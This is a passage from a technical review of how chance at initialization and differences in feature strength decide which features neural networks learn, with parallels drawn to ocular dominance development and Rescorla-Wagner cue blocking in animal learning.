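Averaging helps here only because the networks were trained separately. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks together on CIFAR-100, as one large network with a single loss, accuracy was 73.2%, lower than for a single network. A likely reason is that the ten share one loss, so once any of them has learned a view, the loss does little to make the others learn the second.

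### Evidence from image networks

To check that real images have several sufficient views, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of a trained residual network (ResNet) and used their 64 output channels as input to new networks. With all 64 channels, a single new network scored 76.1% on CIFAR-100 and an ensemble of eight scored 79.6%. They then divided the channels into eight groups and gave each network one group. Single networks fell to 69.2%, but the ensemble still reached 78.2%. With the widest network they tested, which had 160 channels, single networks lost only about a percentage point when given an eighth of them.

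Much of the information in the channels is therefore redundant, as the theory requires. But the experiment doesn't show that chance picks the views, because the networks received different channels by design. Heat maps from ten ordinary networks, all trained on the same data, are more relevant. They show that different networks relied on different parts of the same car images, though they cover only a few images.

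The theory also implies that different seeds alone shouldn't make an ensemble useful. On artificial data drawn from normal distributions, which have no multi-view structure, ensembles gave almost no benefit, even though accuracy often varied more between seeds than it did on the photographs. Distillation should make networks more alike, because each one learns views it would otherwise have missed. On CIFAR-100, averaging ten networks distilled from an ensemble raised accuracy by 1.4 points, from 78.9% to 80.4%, while averaging the original networks raised it by 4.8 points.

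In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested another implication. If every round of self-distillation adds a new random selection of views, the share of missing views should fall from a half to a quarter and then to an eighth, so the second round should improve accuracy by about half as much as the first. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the first round raised accuracy from 95.57% to 95.84%, but the second lowered it to 95.60%. With heavy data augmentation and a different weighting of the teacher's outputs, accuracy kept rising over three rounds, from 97.15% to 97.44%.

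Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their mixed results count against the multi-view account of self-distillation, although the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. The results are weaker evidence against the claim that chance decides which views a network learns, since that claim depends mainly on the behaviour of ensembles.

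### Frequencies inside a neuron

Exact ties also occur in modular addition, the task described earlier of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. The features are again wave frequencies. In the earlier version, the input pattern gave some frequencies larger amplitudes, which determined the order in which the network learned them. Giving every number its own separate input removes that advantage. With p = 23, all 11 frequencies are exactly tied. Doubling every number modulo 23, for example, turns correct sums into other correct sums and a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2. Because 23 is prime, for any two frequencies there is a multiplier that turns one into the other.

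He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on this problem. A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies, but each trained neuron had only one. To explain how a neuron arrives at one frequency, they analysed a network whose neurons square their inputs. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be twice the phase of the input wave minus the phase of the output wave. When D is zero, the two waves are aligned, and the neuron contributes most to the correct answer. While all weights are small,

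dα/dt ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

Misalignment slows a wave's growth. At D = 60° a wave grows half as fast as an aligned wave of the same size, and beyond 90° it shrinks at first. Training also moves D towards zero, faster when the weights are larger. The neuron's output scales with α²β, a product of three factors, so a small lead grows as it does in the toy model with L = 3.

He et al. proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. When the magnitudes differ, a larger initial magnitude also helps. The frequencies don't affect one another during this stage because the weights are still too small to change the error, so the winner outgrows the others without removing their training signal.

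The 512 neurons still covered all 11 frequencies. If each neuron's frequency is random, a network of this size has a negligible chance of missing one, whereas a network with 20 neurons would miss between one and two on average. The multi-view network also has many neurons but learns only one view of each class, because one view is enough to classify most images. A single frequency solves much less of the addition problem. In networks that He and colleagues constructed from 128 neurons of fixed size, the cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and almost zero with all 11.

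Chance therefore determines which neuron learns which frequency, but the network as a whole learns the same set. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes this kind of symmetry breaking, which a later section covers, as common when neurons are interchangeable. The proof for modular addition covers only neurons that square their inputs. Networks of such neurons are often unstable in practice, because a few neurons whose phases happened to start well aligned outgrow the others and dominate the output. The ReLU networks in the experiments did not have this problem.

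### When nothing in the starting weights breaks the tie

In all these cases the starting weights already favour one alternative slightly. But two neurons that start with identical weights stay identical unless something treats them differently. Shuffling the data doesn't separate them, because both receive the same examples in the same order.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, found that rounding errors can be enough to break a tie. They built a convolutional network, ConstNet, in which almost all weights start at zero and all the features in a layer start out identical. Trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary graphics processors, it reached 95.37% accuracy, compared with 95.40% from random starting weights. When they forced the processors to compute deterministically, accuracy was only 24.79%. Adding 1% dropout, which randomly switches off units during training,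 brought it to 95.46%.

The randomness comes from how these processors add numbers. They split a long sum into parts that they compute in parallel, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result, and two runs with the same seed can differ. For example, in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

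Rounding errors this small would not make one feature dominate in the toy model. With L = 3 and both weights starting near 0.01, a lead of one part in ten million grows only about eightyfold before the error reaches zero, so each feature still ends up producing half of the output. The toy model can fit its target without breaking the tie, but ConstNet can't fit its data while its features are identical, so its error stays large and keeps amplifying the differences between them.

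Breaking a tie this way can take time. On some hardware, ConstNet stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, for an unpredictable number of passes through the data before it began to learn. The differences also have to persist as they pass through the network. Blumenfeld and colleagues showed this with a second network of 13 layers. Each layer's starting weights either passed every channel on separately or replaced it with the average of all channels, which removes small differences between them. Accuracy was 94.1% with no averaging layers and 87.9% with five, but only 44.9% with seven and 29.8% when all 13 layers averaged.

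## Near-ties: when a predictive advantage outweighs chance at initialization

Features in real data are rarely tied exactly. One usually predicts the target somewhat better or is somewhat easier to extract, but the random starting weights may favour either. A feature with a large enough advantage wins for practically every seed, while one with a negligible advantage wins for about half of them. The advantage needed to win reliably depends on the multiplicative depth, the size of the starting weights and the noise in training.

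### Head starts when two weights multiply

With L = 2, each weight in the toy model grows at the relative rate 2a(1 − f), so

u₁ = u₁(0) · exp(2a₁R)

u₂ = u₂(0) · exp(2a₂R)

where R is the shared error accumulated since the start of training. Suppose feature 1 is stronger and starts at u₁(0) = ε, but feature 2 starts h times as large. The two finish roughly level if both weights get close to 1 at the same R. Taking logarithms gives the condition for this:

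1 − a₂/a₁ ≈ ln(h) / ln(1/ε)

The left side is the fraction by which feature 2 is weaker. The head start h contributes a fixed amount to the right side, while ln(1/ε) grows as the starting weights shrink. Smaller starting weights therefore let a smaller advantage cancel the same head start, but the effect is only logarithmic.

The next table gives exact solutions for a twofold head start and also includes L = 3. A feature counts as the winner if it supplies more than half of the final output.

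| Starting value of u₁ (u₂ starts at twice this) | How much weaker feature 2 must be, L = 2 | How much weaker feature 2 must be, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 7% | 50% |

With L = 2, the ratio of the two weights changes only because their strengths differ. Smaller initial weights take longer to remove the error, so the difference in strength has more time to change the ratio.

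### Head starts when three or more weights multiply

For L of 3 or more, the head start grows too. As in the calculation of learning times, 1/u^(L−2) falls at a rate proportional to the feature's strength and to the remaining error, and the feature takes off when this quantity gets close to zero. If the weights start small, feature 1 gets there first when

a₁ · u₁(0)^(L−2) > a₂ · u₂(0)^(L−2)

Shrinking all the starting weights by the same factor no longer helps the stronger feature, because it changes both sides equally. A twofold head start cancels a twofold difference in strength when L = 3 and a fourfold difference when L = 4.

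How often the weaker feature wins then depends on how unequal the starting weights are. The table below assumes they are absolute values of independent normal draws, as in the previous section.

| Advantage of feature 1 | L = 2, starting size 0.01 | L = 2, starting size 0.0001 | L = 3, any small start | L = 4, any small start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% stronger | 35% | 24% | 47% | 48% |
| Twice as strong | 0.6% | 0.006% | 30% | 39% |
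| Ten times as strong | almost 0 | almost 0 | 6% | 19% |

Once one feature is twice as strong as the other, chance has little influence with L = 2, but with L = 3 the weaker feature still wins in 30% of seeds. The figures for L = 3 and L = 4 are high partly because a single normal draw is often close to zero, which leaves one feature far behind. Networks with many neurons per feature have smaller relative head starts.

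### The same rule for images, tensors and mixed signals

The proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that networks learn one of two views of each class also covers views of unequal strength. Let Λ₁ be the best starting match between view 1 and any of the neurons for its class. Let S₁ measure how strongly the view appears in training, by adding up the q-th power of its size in each image patch and averaging over images. Here q is the power in the smoothed ReLU. View 1 belongs to what the paper calls the "lottery winning" set if

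Λ₁ ≥ Λ₂ · (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + 1/log²m)

where m is the number of neurons per class. The last factor is a safety margin that excludes classes too close to call. Without it, raising both sides to the power q − 2 gives S₁Λ₁^(q−2) > S₂Λ₂^(q−2), which is the toy model's condition with S as the strength and q as the depth.

S depends strongly on the size of a view. With q = 4, a view that is 10% larger in every patch has a 46% larger S, enough to cancel a 21% head start. But Allen-Zhu and Li show that even when one view is consistently larger, initialization can reverse the order in which the network learns the two.

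A similar condition decides which hidden signal an algorithm finds first in tensor principal component analysis. A tensor is a table of numbers with p indices instead of the two of a matrix, and the task is to recover several hidden directions, of strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from noisy tensors. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, analysed an algorithm that adjusts one estimate per direction. For p of 3 or more, the first pair to align is the one with the largest value of

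λᵢ · λⱼ · m(0)^(p−2)

where m(0) is the starting overlap between direction i and estimate j. Once they align, neither can pair with anything else, and the next-largest remaining pair grows.

They also proved that, if all starting overlaps are positive, every estimate finds its own direction with probability at least 90% when each direction is about 145 times as strong as the next for p = 3, or about 21,000 times for p = 4. Much smaller ratios would probably also suffice. In the toy model with two features, the stronger one wins in 90% of seeds when it is 6.3 times as strong as the other for L = 3, and 40 times for L = 4. In both settings, each extra factor in the product makes the starting values harder to outweigh.

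The matrix case, p = 2, behaves like L = 2. If the strengths are far enough apart, each estimate recovers its own direction despite a random start. With equal strengths, the estimates recover only the space that the directions span, and individual estimates can remain mixtures of directions. *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) reports the same selection rule for gradient flow on a fixed set of observations. This setting requires more observations than using a fresh sample at every step, because the noise no longer stays small after the first direction is recovered.

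### A boundary between two outcomes

In independent component analysis, an algorithm separates a mixture of signals by searching for directions in which the data are least like a normal distribution. Genç, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA*, derived equations for how several estimates learn at once. For two components and an update based on the cube of the signal, they found the line that separates starts leading to component 1 from starts leading to component 2:

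Q₁₂ = ± √(κ₁/κ₂) · Q₁₁

Here Q₁₁ and Q₁₂ are the first estimate's overlaps with the two components. Each κ is a component's fourth moment minus 3, which is zero for a normal distribution. Squaring both sides gives κ₁Q₁₁² = κ₂Q₁₂², which is the toy model's boundary for L = 4 with κ as the strength.

In one simulation by Genç and colleagues, κ was about −1.11 for component 1 and −2 for component 2. By the formula, the first estimate learns component 1 only if its initial overlap with component 1 is at least 34% larger than its overlap with component 2. It started with equal overlaps of 0.3 and learned component 2. The second estimate had also begun to learn component 2, but the algorithm keeps the estimates at right angles to each other, so the second had to unlearn component 2 and learn component 1 instead. When Genç and colleagues changed component 1's κ to about −1.64, the required difference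 in overlap fell to about 10%. In that simulation, the first estimate moved towards both components before settling on component 2.

The algorithm can still recover both components, so the competition mainly determines which estimate learns which component. If the learning rate is too high, the competition can also affect what the algorithm learns overall. With ten components, the number recovered fell in steps as the learning rate rose, and these drops came at lower learning rates when several estimates initially overlapped the same component.

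Tachet des Combes and colleagues found a comparable boundary for a ReLU neuron trained on cross-entropy. The neuron initially responds to an example from each class, and training makes it specialize in one of them. Let α and β be its responses to classes 1 and 2, and z its output weight, where a positive z favours class 1. The neuron ended up responding only to class 1 when it started from α = β = z = 0.1. It ended up responding only to class 2 when it started from α = 0.2, β = 0.9 and z = 0.2, even though its output weight initially favoured class 1. On the boundary, z shrinks to zero and the neuron keeps responding to both classes without helping to distinguish them.

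### Adding noise during training

These boundaries assume that the starting weights and the data determine everything that follows. Random batches add noise, which can push a run across the boundary while the features are still nearly level. Let z now be feature 1's lead over feature 2. A simple model of the lead near a tie is

dz = (k·z + b) dt + s dW

where k is the rate at which an existing lead grows, b is the push from feature 1's advantage, and dW is random noise, which s scales. Multiplying the solution by exp(−kt) removes the exponential growth. As t increases, what remains approaches

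z(0) + b/k + noise with variance s²/(2k)

The sign of this sum decides the winner. If the initial lead is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(feature 1 wins) = Φ( (μ + b/k) / √(σ² + s²/(2k)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An advantage acts like an extra head start of b/k, and noise acts like extra variation in the starting weights.

For the toy model with L of 3 or more, a natural measure of the lead is ln(u₁/u₂), which makes b/k equal to ln(a₁/a₂)/(L − 2). Suppose L = 3, there is no average head start, and the standard deviation is 0.06 from initialization and 0.08 from training noise, which combine to √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. If feature 1 is 1% stronger, b/k is 0.01 and feature 1 wins with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%. If it is 22% stronger, b/k is 0.2 and it wins with probability Φ(2), or 98%.

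A 54% win rate is hard to tell from an exact tie. The expected excess of wins would reach two standard errors only after more than 600 runs. With 20 runs, even a feature that wins 70% or 80% of the time could easily appear tied.

Early noise matters most, because noise that arrives at time t is weighted by exp(−kt). About 86% of the noise variance comes from the first 1/k units of time. After that, the lead has usually grown too large for noise of the same size to reverse.

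With L = 2, an existing relative lead does not grow by itself, so k is zero and the formula needs a different form. If the competition lasts for a time T before the error disappears, the probability is

Φ( (μ + b·T) / √(σ² + s²·T) )

The advantage now grows in proportion to T, but the noise grows only in proportion to √T. A longer competition therefore favours the stronger feature, which is why a small initialization helps that feature when L = 2.

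Both versions assume that b, k and s stay constant. In the toy model, leads grow faster as the weights get larger, so the formula describes behaviour near a tie rather than a whole training run.

### Counting winners as the strengths change

The most direct test is to change the relative strength of two features in small steps and train from many seeds at each step. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) did something close to this in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*. They gave a small transformer sequences of 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, followed by a copy of one item without its label. The network could predict the missing label by memorizing the label of every item in the dataset, or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label. Both strategies work on all the training data, but only copying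 works for new items.

The outcome depended on K, the number of different items in the dataset. A larger K slows memorization because there are more labels to learn, but copying takes about as long. The networks memorized the labels and did not learn to copy when K was well below 10,000, and they consistently learned to copy when K was well above it. Near this threshold, seeds split into two groups, with few networks in between.

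They attribute this to the competition described so far. Memorization reduces the remaining error, which slows learning to copy, and if memorization finishes first, the network never learns to copy. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial values of the attention weights, so different seeds can change which strategy finishes first. A limit on how much the network can memorize would also favour copying at large K, but for this network their results better supported the explanation based on learning speeds.

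The same equations show how a small regularity in the data can remove the influence of chance. Copying depends on β, which determines how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and w, which determines how much the attended label affects the output. If every sequence contained exactly 50 positive and 50 negative labels, then while w and β are near zero, their sum would follow the equation for the lead with b = 0. A run would learn to copy if the sum started positive, and would head for a different and possibly worse solution if it started negative.

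In the actual task, the labels are random, so most sequences contain slightly more of one label than the other. The missing label is a little more likely to be the more common one, which pushes w upwards. In the linearized equations, b/k is then about 1, much larger than typical starting values of w and β. Training therefore moves towards copying for almost every seed, but it may not get there before memorization finishes.

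Winning this competition can be temporary. When the attention weights were regularized more strongly than the rest of the network, networks that had learned to copy lost the ability after much longer training, as they slowly memorized the labels instead.

### What else moves the threshold

**Width** reduces the influence of chance when the best-matching neuron decides the outcome. In Allen-Zhu and Li's condition, each view's head start is its best match among m neurons. As m increases, each view's best match improves slowly, and the relative difference between the two best matches shrinks. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the weaker view's chance of winning falls no faster than some power of m. The table shows approximate chances for q = 4 and normally distributed starting weights. Its first row uses a single positive starting weight per view, as in the toy model.

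| Neurons per class | Weaker view wins if S₁ is 10% larger than S₂ | Weaker view wins if S₁ is twice S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 39% |
| 100 | 42% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 0.1% |

If the weaker view has a 7% chance of winning in each network, there is about a 50% chance that all ten networks in an ensemble miss it.

In gradient flow, the learning rate only changes the time scale, but with random batches it also affects the noise, whose variance s² is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Lowering the learning rate therefore makes the stronger feature prevail more reliably, unless differences at initialization dominate. In that case, σ is the larger term under the square root, and reducing the training noise has little effect.

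**Correlation** between the features determines whether the winner keeps its lead. The toy model assumes that either feature can remove all of the error. Suppose instead that both features have strength 1 and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ below 1. Each feature then has its own error:

error for feature 1 = 1 − w₁ − ρ·w₂

error for feature 2 = 1 − w₂ − ρ·w₁

When feature 1 has grown to w₁ = 1, an error of 1 − ρ remains for feature 2, which keeps growing slowly. Both weights eventually reach 1/(1 + ρ), whichever feature was ahead.

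The delay can still be long. With L = 3 and starting values of 0.011 and 0.010, feature 1 takes about 30 time units to learn. Feature 2 then takes about another 30 if ρ = 0.9, or about another 300 if ρ = 0.99. If training stops after feature 1 is learned but before feature 2 is, chance appears to have determined which feature the network learned, although longer training would have produced the same balanced solution whichever feature started larger. Gradient starvation under cross-entropy can make this imbalance last much longer.

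The training targets can also keep the error signal for the slower feature from disappearing. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) studies a method that trains on the average of two examples and the average of their labels. For a simplified version of the multi-view data, the paper proves that ordinary training learns exactly one feature in nearly every class, while this method learns both in every class. With this method, the initial lead therefore affects only which feature is learned first.

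In the paper's experiments, the researchers paired each training image with a second image from a fixed, different class, then blanked out the second image in testing. On CIFAR-100, test error averaged over five runs fell from 69.3% with ordinary training to 53.6% with the paper's version of mixing. The standard version, which mixes examples in random proportions, did about equally well at 53.4%. These averages fit the theory, but they do not show how often each feature won in individual runs.

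### Where toy thresholds may fail in large networks

The toy conditions rely on small starting weights. At the ordinary starting size that Zhou and colleagues studied, a neuron's growth depends on all the other neurons as well as on its own starting value, so a threshold that compares only two starting values is incomplete.

The right value of L for a deep network is also unclear. Rawal and DeWeese found that learning times depend on the number of layers that start small rather than the total number, so a network with fifty layers may behave like a toy model with a much smaller L. This matters because the thresholds for L = 2 and L = 3 depend so differently on starting size. Feature strengths can also change during training. When early layers learn to extract a feature more clearly, it becomes more available to later layers, and its strength at initialization may no longer predict which feature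 wins.

Some thresholds may have causes other than competition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds in the diversity of the training data. Near the lower one, the outcome depends on whether a memorizing or a generalizing circuit forms first. The higher one probably reflects a limit on how many tasks the network can represent and retrieve. Changing the starting weights could shift the lower threshold but probably would not remove a capacity limit.

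For a large network, measuring the threshold is therefore safer than calculating it. If the normal formula holds, the share of seeds in which feature 1 wins follows an S-shaped curve as its advantage increases. At the 50% point, the advantage exactly cancels any average head start, and the distance from there to the 84% point is one standard deviation of the combined randomness. Hermann and Lampinen varied an easy feature's predictivity in steps, but they kept the initial weights fixed, so their results cannot provide this curve. Running such an experiment twice, once varying only the data order and once varying only the initial weights, would show how much of the randomness comes from each.

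## Competition in brains and animal learning: ocular dominance and cue blocking

Neuroscientists and psychologists developed theories of competing inputs decades before anyone studied feature competition in deep networks. In the developing visual cortex, connections from the two eyes compete for a limited total weight onto the same cells. In animal conditioning, a tone and a light compete to reduce a shared error in predicting food or a shock. Both kinds of competition have counterparts in gradient descent.

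### Hebbian growth under a fixed budget

A synapse is the connection through which one nerve cell affects another, and models represent its strength by a weight. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Suppose a cell's output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two inputs, measured from their averages. Hebb's rule changes each weight at a rate equal to the average product of its input and the output. If both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is c, then

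dw₁/dt = w₁ + c·w₂

dw₂/dt = c·w₁ + w₂

These equations contain no target or error, so nothing stops the weights from growing. Their sum grows exponentially at rate 1 + c and their difference at rate 1 − c. When c is positive, the difference therefore shrinks relative to the sum, and the weights become proportionally more equal. Hebb's rule alone makes the weights unstable without creating competition between them.

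Modellers usually add a limit, for instance that the two weights must always add up to 1 and neither can fall below zero. One input can then gain only at the other's expense. Miller and MacKay showed in *The Role of Constraints in Hebbian Learning* (1994) that the outcome depends on how the model enforces the limit. Let D be the difference w₁ − w₂. Subtracting the same amount from both weights leaves D alone, so it keeps growing:

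dD/dt = (1 − c)·D

Rescaling both weights by the same factor shrinks D too. To hold the total constant, it has to cancel growth at rate 1 + c, which leaves

dD/dt = (1 − c)·D − (1 + c)·D = −2c·D

If c = 0.5 and the weights start at 0.51 and 0.49, subtraction gives the first input all the weight by time 7.8, whereas rescaling makes the weights equal to five decimal places by then. Rescaling produces a single winner here only if the inputs are negatively correlated.

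Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the weights, so the larger weight can extend its lead only by growing faster relative to its size. Under Hebb's rule, the relative growth rate of w₁ is 1 + c·w₂/w₁, which is lower for the larger weight when c is positive. A rule with faster-than-proportional growth, like the toy model's with L = 3, could produce a single winner even with rescaling. *An Analysis of Synaptic Normalization in a General Class of Hebbian Models* gives a counterexample to the common belief that no Hebbian model with rescaling can separate positively correlated inputs. The counterexample is a model based on neurotrophic factors, chemicals that support the growth of nerve cells.

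Subtraction also gives a simple condition for inputs of unequal strength. If their variances are v₁ and v₂, both larger than their covariance c, the first input wins when

(v₁ − c) · w₁(0) > (v₂ − c) · w₂(0)

This has the same form as the toy model's condition for L = 3, in which each side is a strength multiplied by a starting weight.

### Competitive learning in artificial units

Rumelhart and Zipser (1985), in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning*, applied a similar constraint to artificial units. Each unit in a group has a total weight of 1, divided among its input lines. The unit that responds most strongly to a pattern wins, and only the winner learns. It reduces each of its weights by a small fraction and divides the total removed equally among the lines that are active in that pattern.

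Suppose pattern A activates lines 1 and 2, and pattern B activates lines 3 and 4. A unit that responds to A with 0.55 must respond to B with 0.45, because its weights add up to 1. If a second unit has these responses reversed, the first wins A and the second wins B. When the first unit wins A, it redistributes a tenth of its weight to the active lines. Its response to A rises to 0.595 and its response to B falls to 0.405, so it is more likely to win A next time. The random starting weights determine which unit represents which pattern, but each pattern gets a unit, since a unit that is ahead on A must be behind on B.

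With many patterns, the budget does not guarantee such a division. A unit that never wins does not learn, so Rumelhart and Zipser also considered a version in which losing units learn slowly. They described competitive learning as essentially nonassociative, meaning it sorts inputs without learning to predict anything from them. Adding correlated stimuli to the input could act as a kind of teacher, leading units to detect features they would otherwise have missed.

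The method of enforcing the budget also matters here. Goodhill and Barrow (1994), in *The Role of Weight Normalization in Competitive Learning*, found that rescaling spread the units out to represent typical inputs evenly. Subtraction moved each unit's weights towards a single input line, so the units came to represent extreme inputs.

### Two eyes and one cortex

Signals from the two eyes travel through separate layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus before reaching the primary visual cortex. Many cells there respond to both eyes but more strongly to one, a property called ocular dominance. Cells dominated by the same eye lie together in columns that run through the depth of the cortex. In his Nobel lecture, Wiesel described the incoming fibres in a monkey as forming branching bands about half a millimetre wide that alternate between the two eyes.

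Miller, Keller and Stryker (1988), in *Models of Ocular Dominance Column Formation*, and in a fuller paper the following year, showed how Hebbian competition could create this pattern from almost uniform connections. Their model includes the spread of each incoming fibre, the correlations within and between the eyes, and the influence of activity at one point in the cortex on synaptic growth at another. A simplified version leaves out the spread of the fibres. If L and R are the weights from the left and right eyes at each position, c is the correlation between the eyes, and I is the influence between positions, then before any limit applies

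dL(x)/dt = sum over y of I(x − y) · [L(y) + c·R(y)]

dR(x)/dt = sum over y of I(x − y) · [c·L(y) + R(y)]

A subtractive limit holds L + R constant at every position and drops out of the equation for the difference, D = L − R:

dD(x)/dt = (1 − c) · sum over y of I(x − y) · D(y)

The left eye becomes dominant wherever D grows positive, and the right eye wherever D grows negative. Without the sum over positions, this is the equation for two inputs to one cell, and which eye dominates each cell would be independent of the other cells. The influence between positions makes neighbouring cells become dominated by the same eye.

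To see how this creates stripes, suppose a difference at one position reinforces the same difference there with strength 1 and at its immediate neighbours with strength ½, but opposes it three positions away with strength ½. A wave that repeats every P positions then grows at a rate proportional to

1 + cos(2π/P) − cos(6π/P)

The value is 2.5 for P = 6, 1.9 for P = 12, and 1 for a preference that is the same everywhere. With c = 0, the six-position wave outgrows the uniform preference by a factor of about 400 in four time units. The cortex ends up with stripes about three positions wide, even if the starting weights slightly favour one eye overall.

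The small random differences in the starting weights determine where each stripe lies and which eye it responds to. They have little effect on the width of the stripes, which in this example depends on the influence between cortical positions. Correlations between inputs mainly determine whether cells come to respond to just one eye. Miller and colleagues found that cells reliably do so if nearby inputs from the same eye tend to fire together and inputs from that eye are not negatively correlated within the reach of a single fibre.

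### Closing one eye

Hubel and Wiesel gave one eye of a kitten a large advantage by sewing the other shut just before the eyes would normally have opened and leaving it closed for several months. As *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts, the vast majority of cells in the visual cortex then responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The kittens saw very poorly with the eye that had been sewn shut once it was reopened. The same procedure had a much weaker effect in an adult cat.

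Disuse alone does not explain the loss. When Wiesel and Hubel closed both eyes, many cells remained responsive, so a deprived eye suffers more when its rival is active. The two-input model agrees with this. Suppose the eyes' activities have variance 1 and correlation 0.5 when both are open. If closure reduces the size of one eye's activity by a fifth without changing the correlation, its variance falls to 0.64 and the covariance to 0.4. The condition for winning then becomes

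0.6 · w(open) > 0.24 · w(closed)

The closed eye can keep a cell only if it starts with more than 2.5 times the open eye's weight. If closure halves the closed eye's activity, the right-hand side becomes zero, and the open eye wins every cell where it has any weight. Random differences that would otherwise have given each eye about half the cells then have no effect.

The difference between kittens and adults is harder to derive from these equations, which do not include ageing. Altered vision affects the circuit most during an early stretch of life that researchers call the critical period. In rats and mice, this period lasts from about 21 to 35 days after birth. Takahata (2024) reports in *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* that monkeys' columns are most easily altered immediately after birth and become stable within two or three months.

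### Do the columns form by competition?

An experiment by Stryker and Harris was once the strongest evidence that ocular dominance columns need activity to form. They blocked activity in both retinas of cats from 14 to 45 days after birth and found no separate columns at the end. In their 2002 review, *Development of cortical circuits*, Katz and Crowley pointed out that later work had found columns already present at 14 days. The blockade had therefore probably mixed connections that were already separate, so the experiment showed only that columns need activity to persist.

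Crowley and Katz had also removed both eyes from young ferrets before the geniculate layers separated. Fibres from the different layers still formed columns in the cortex. Retinal activity could not have driven this, and the researchers suggested that molecular signals might guide the fibres instead.

One reply is that the geniculate nucleus remains active after the eyes are removed. Recordings from awake ferrets showed that spontaneous activity there was more strongly correlated within the layers serving one eye than between layers serving different eyes, as the competition model requires. When experimenters transplant a third eye into a frog, the new eye's fibres and those of a normal eye form alternating stripes in a brain region that normally receives input from only one eye. These stripes depend on retinal activity, and a frog is unlikely to have inherited a molecular plan for a third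 eye. Activity-dependent competition can therefore create stripes, although this doesn't establish that it does so in a normal cat or monkey.

Other evidence casts doubt on the model's nearly even starting point. In young cats, cortical cells initially respond almost exclusively to the eye on the opposite side of the head. Responses to the eye on the same side develop later and depend on vision. Crair, Gillespie and Stryker reported this in 1998 and concluded that Hebbian competition was unlikely to explain how the later responses appear.

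Many researchers now separate the formation of columns from their maintenance and later adjustment. According to *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, Crowley and Katz hold that molecular guidance forms the columns, and that activity then maintains them and allows them to change during the critical period. The paper still treats spontaneous activity as a plausible contributor to the early organization of the visual cortex. If formation and maintenance are separate, the eye-closure experiments remain good evidence for competition, but they don't show how normal columns first form.

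Takahata reports that in rats, fibres from the eye on the same side form patches before the eyes open, but cortical cells don't develop clear preferences until about 35 days after birth. Rearing rats in the dark prevents this later maturation. Takahata therefore suggests that closing an eye in the critical period interferes with unfinished development and does not merely reorganize a finished circuit. The early patches might still depend on molecular guidance, but as of 2024 nobody had found an effective attractant for ocular dominance columns.

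Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, found ocular dominance clusters about 160 micrometres across in mice, although several theories had predicted that mice would have none. The clusters varied noticeably between animals, which might reflect natural variation in how they form or, as Goltstein and colleagues note, slight differences in experimental conditions. Research on whether molecular cues guide column formation has moved slowly because most of it used ferrets and cats, whose genes are difficult to manipulate. Columns in rodents may make it possible to test this directly.

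### Blocking and overshadowing

Cues compete differently in conditioning experiments. In experiments published in the late 1960s, Leon Kamin first taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. These rats showed little fear of the light when Kamin presented it alone, but rats that had not been trained on the noise first did fear it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Kamin measured fear by how much a cue reduced the rats' lever-pressing for food, on a scale from 0 for complete suppression to 0.5 for none. The light scored 0.45 in the rats trained on the noise first and 0.05 in the others.

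Overshadowing needs no earlier training. If two cues always appear together, a more noticeable one can reduce what the animal learns about the other. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained both effects in 1972 with a rule that updates the associative strength V of each cue present on a trial:

change in V = α · β · (λ − total V of all cues present)

The parameter α is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the maximum associative strength the outcome can support. The bracketed term is the error shared by all the cues present. An animal learns when the outcome surprises it. If it has already learned that a tone predicts the outcome, the outcome surprises it little, so it learns little about a light presented with the tone.

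Suppose λ = 1 and α·β = 0.2 for both a tone and a light. Each stage of training has 20 trials.

| Training | Final strength of the light |
|---|---|
| Light alone | 0.99 |
| Tone and light together | 0.50 |
| Tone alone, then both together | 0.006 |

In the last row, the tone reaches 0.988 in the first stage, and the two cues then divide the remaining error of 0.012 equally. Doubling the tone's salience in the second row lowers the light's final value from 0.50 to 0.33.

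Every rat that follows the blocking schedule should therefore neglect the light, whatever small differences existed at the start, because the order of training rather than chance determines which cue wins. With equal saliences and simultaneous training, the rule gives each cue half of the association. It doesn't amplify a small initial lead, so it cannot explain why two identically treated animals might rely on different cues.

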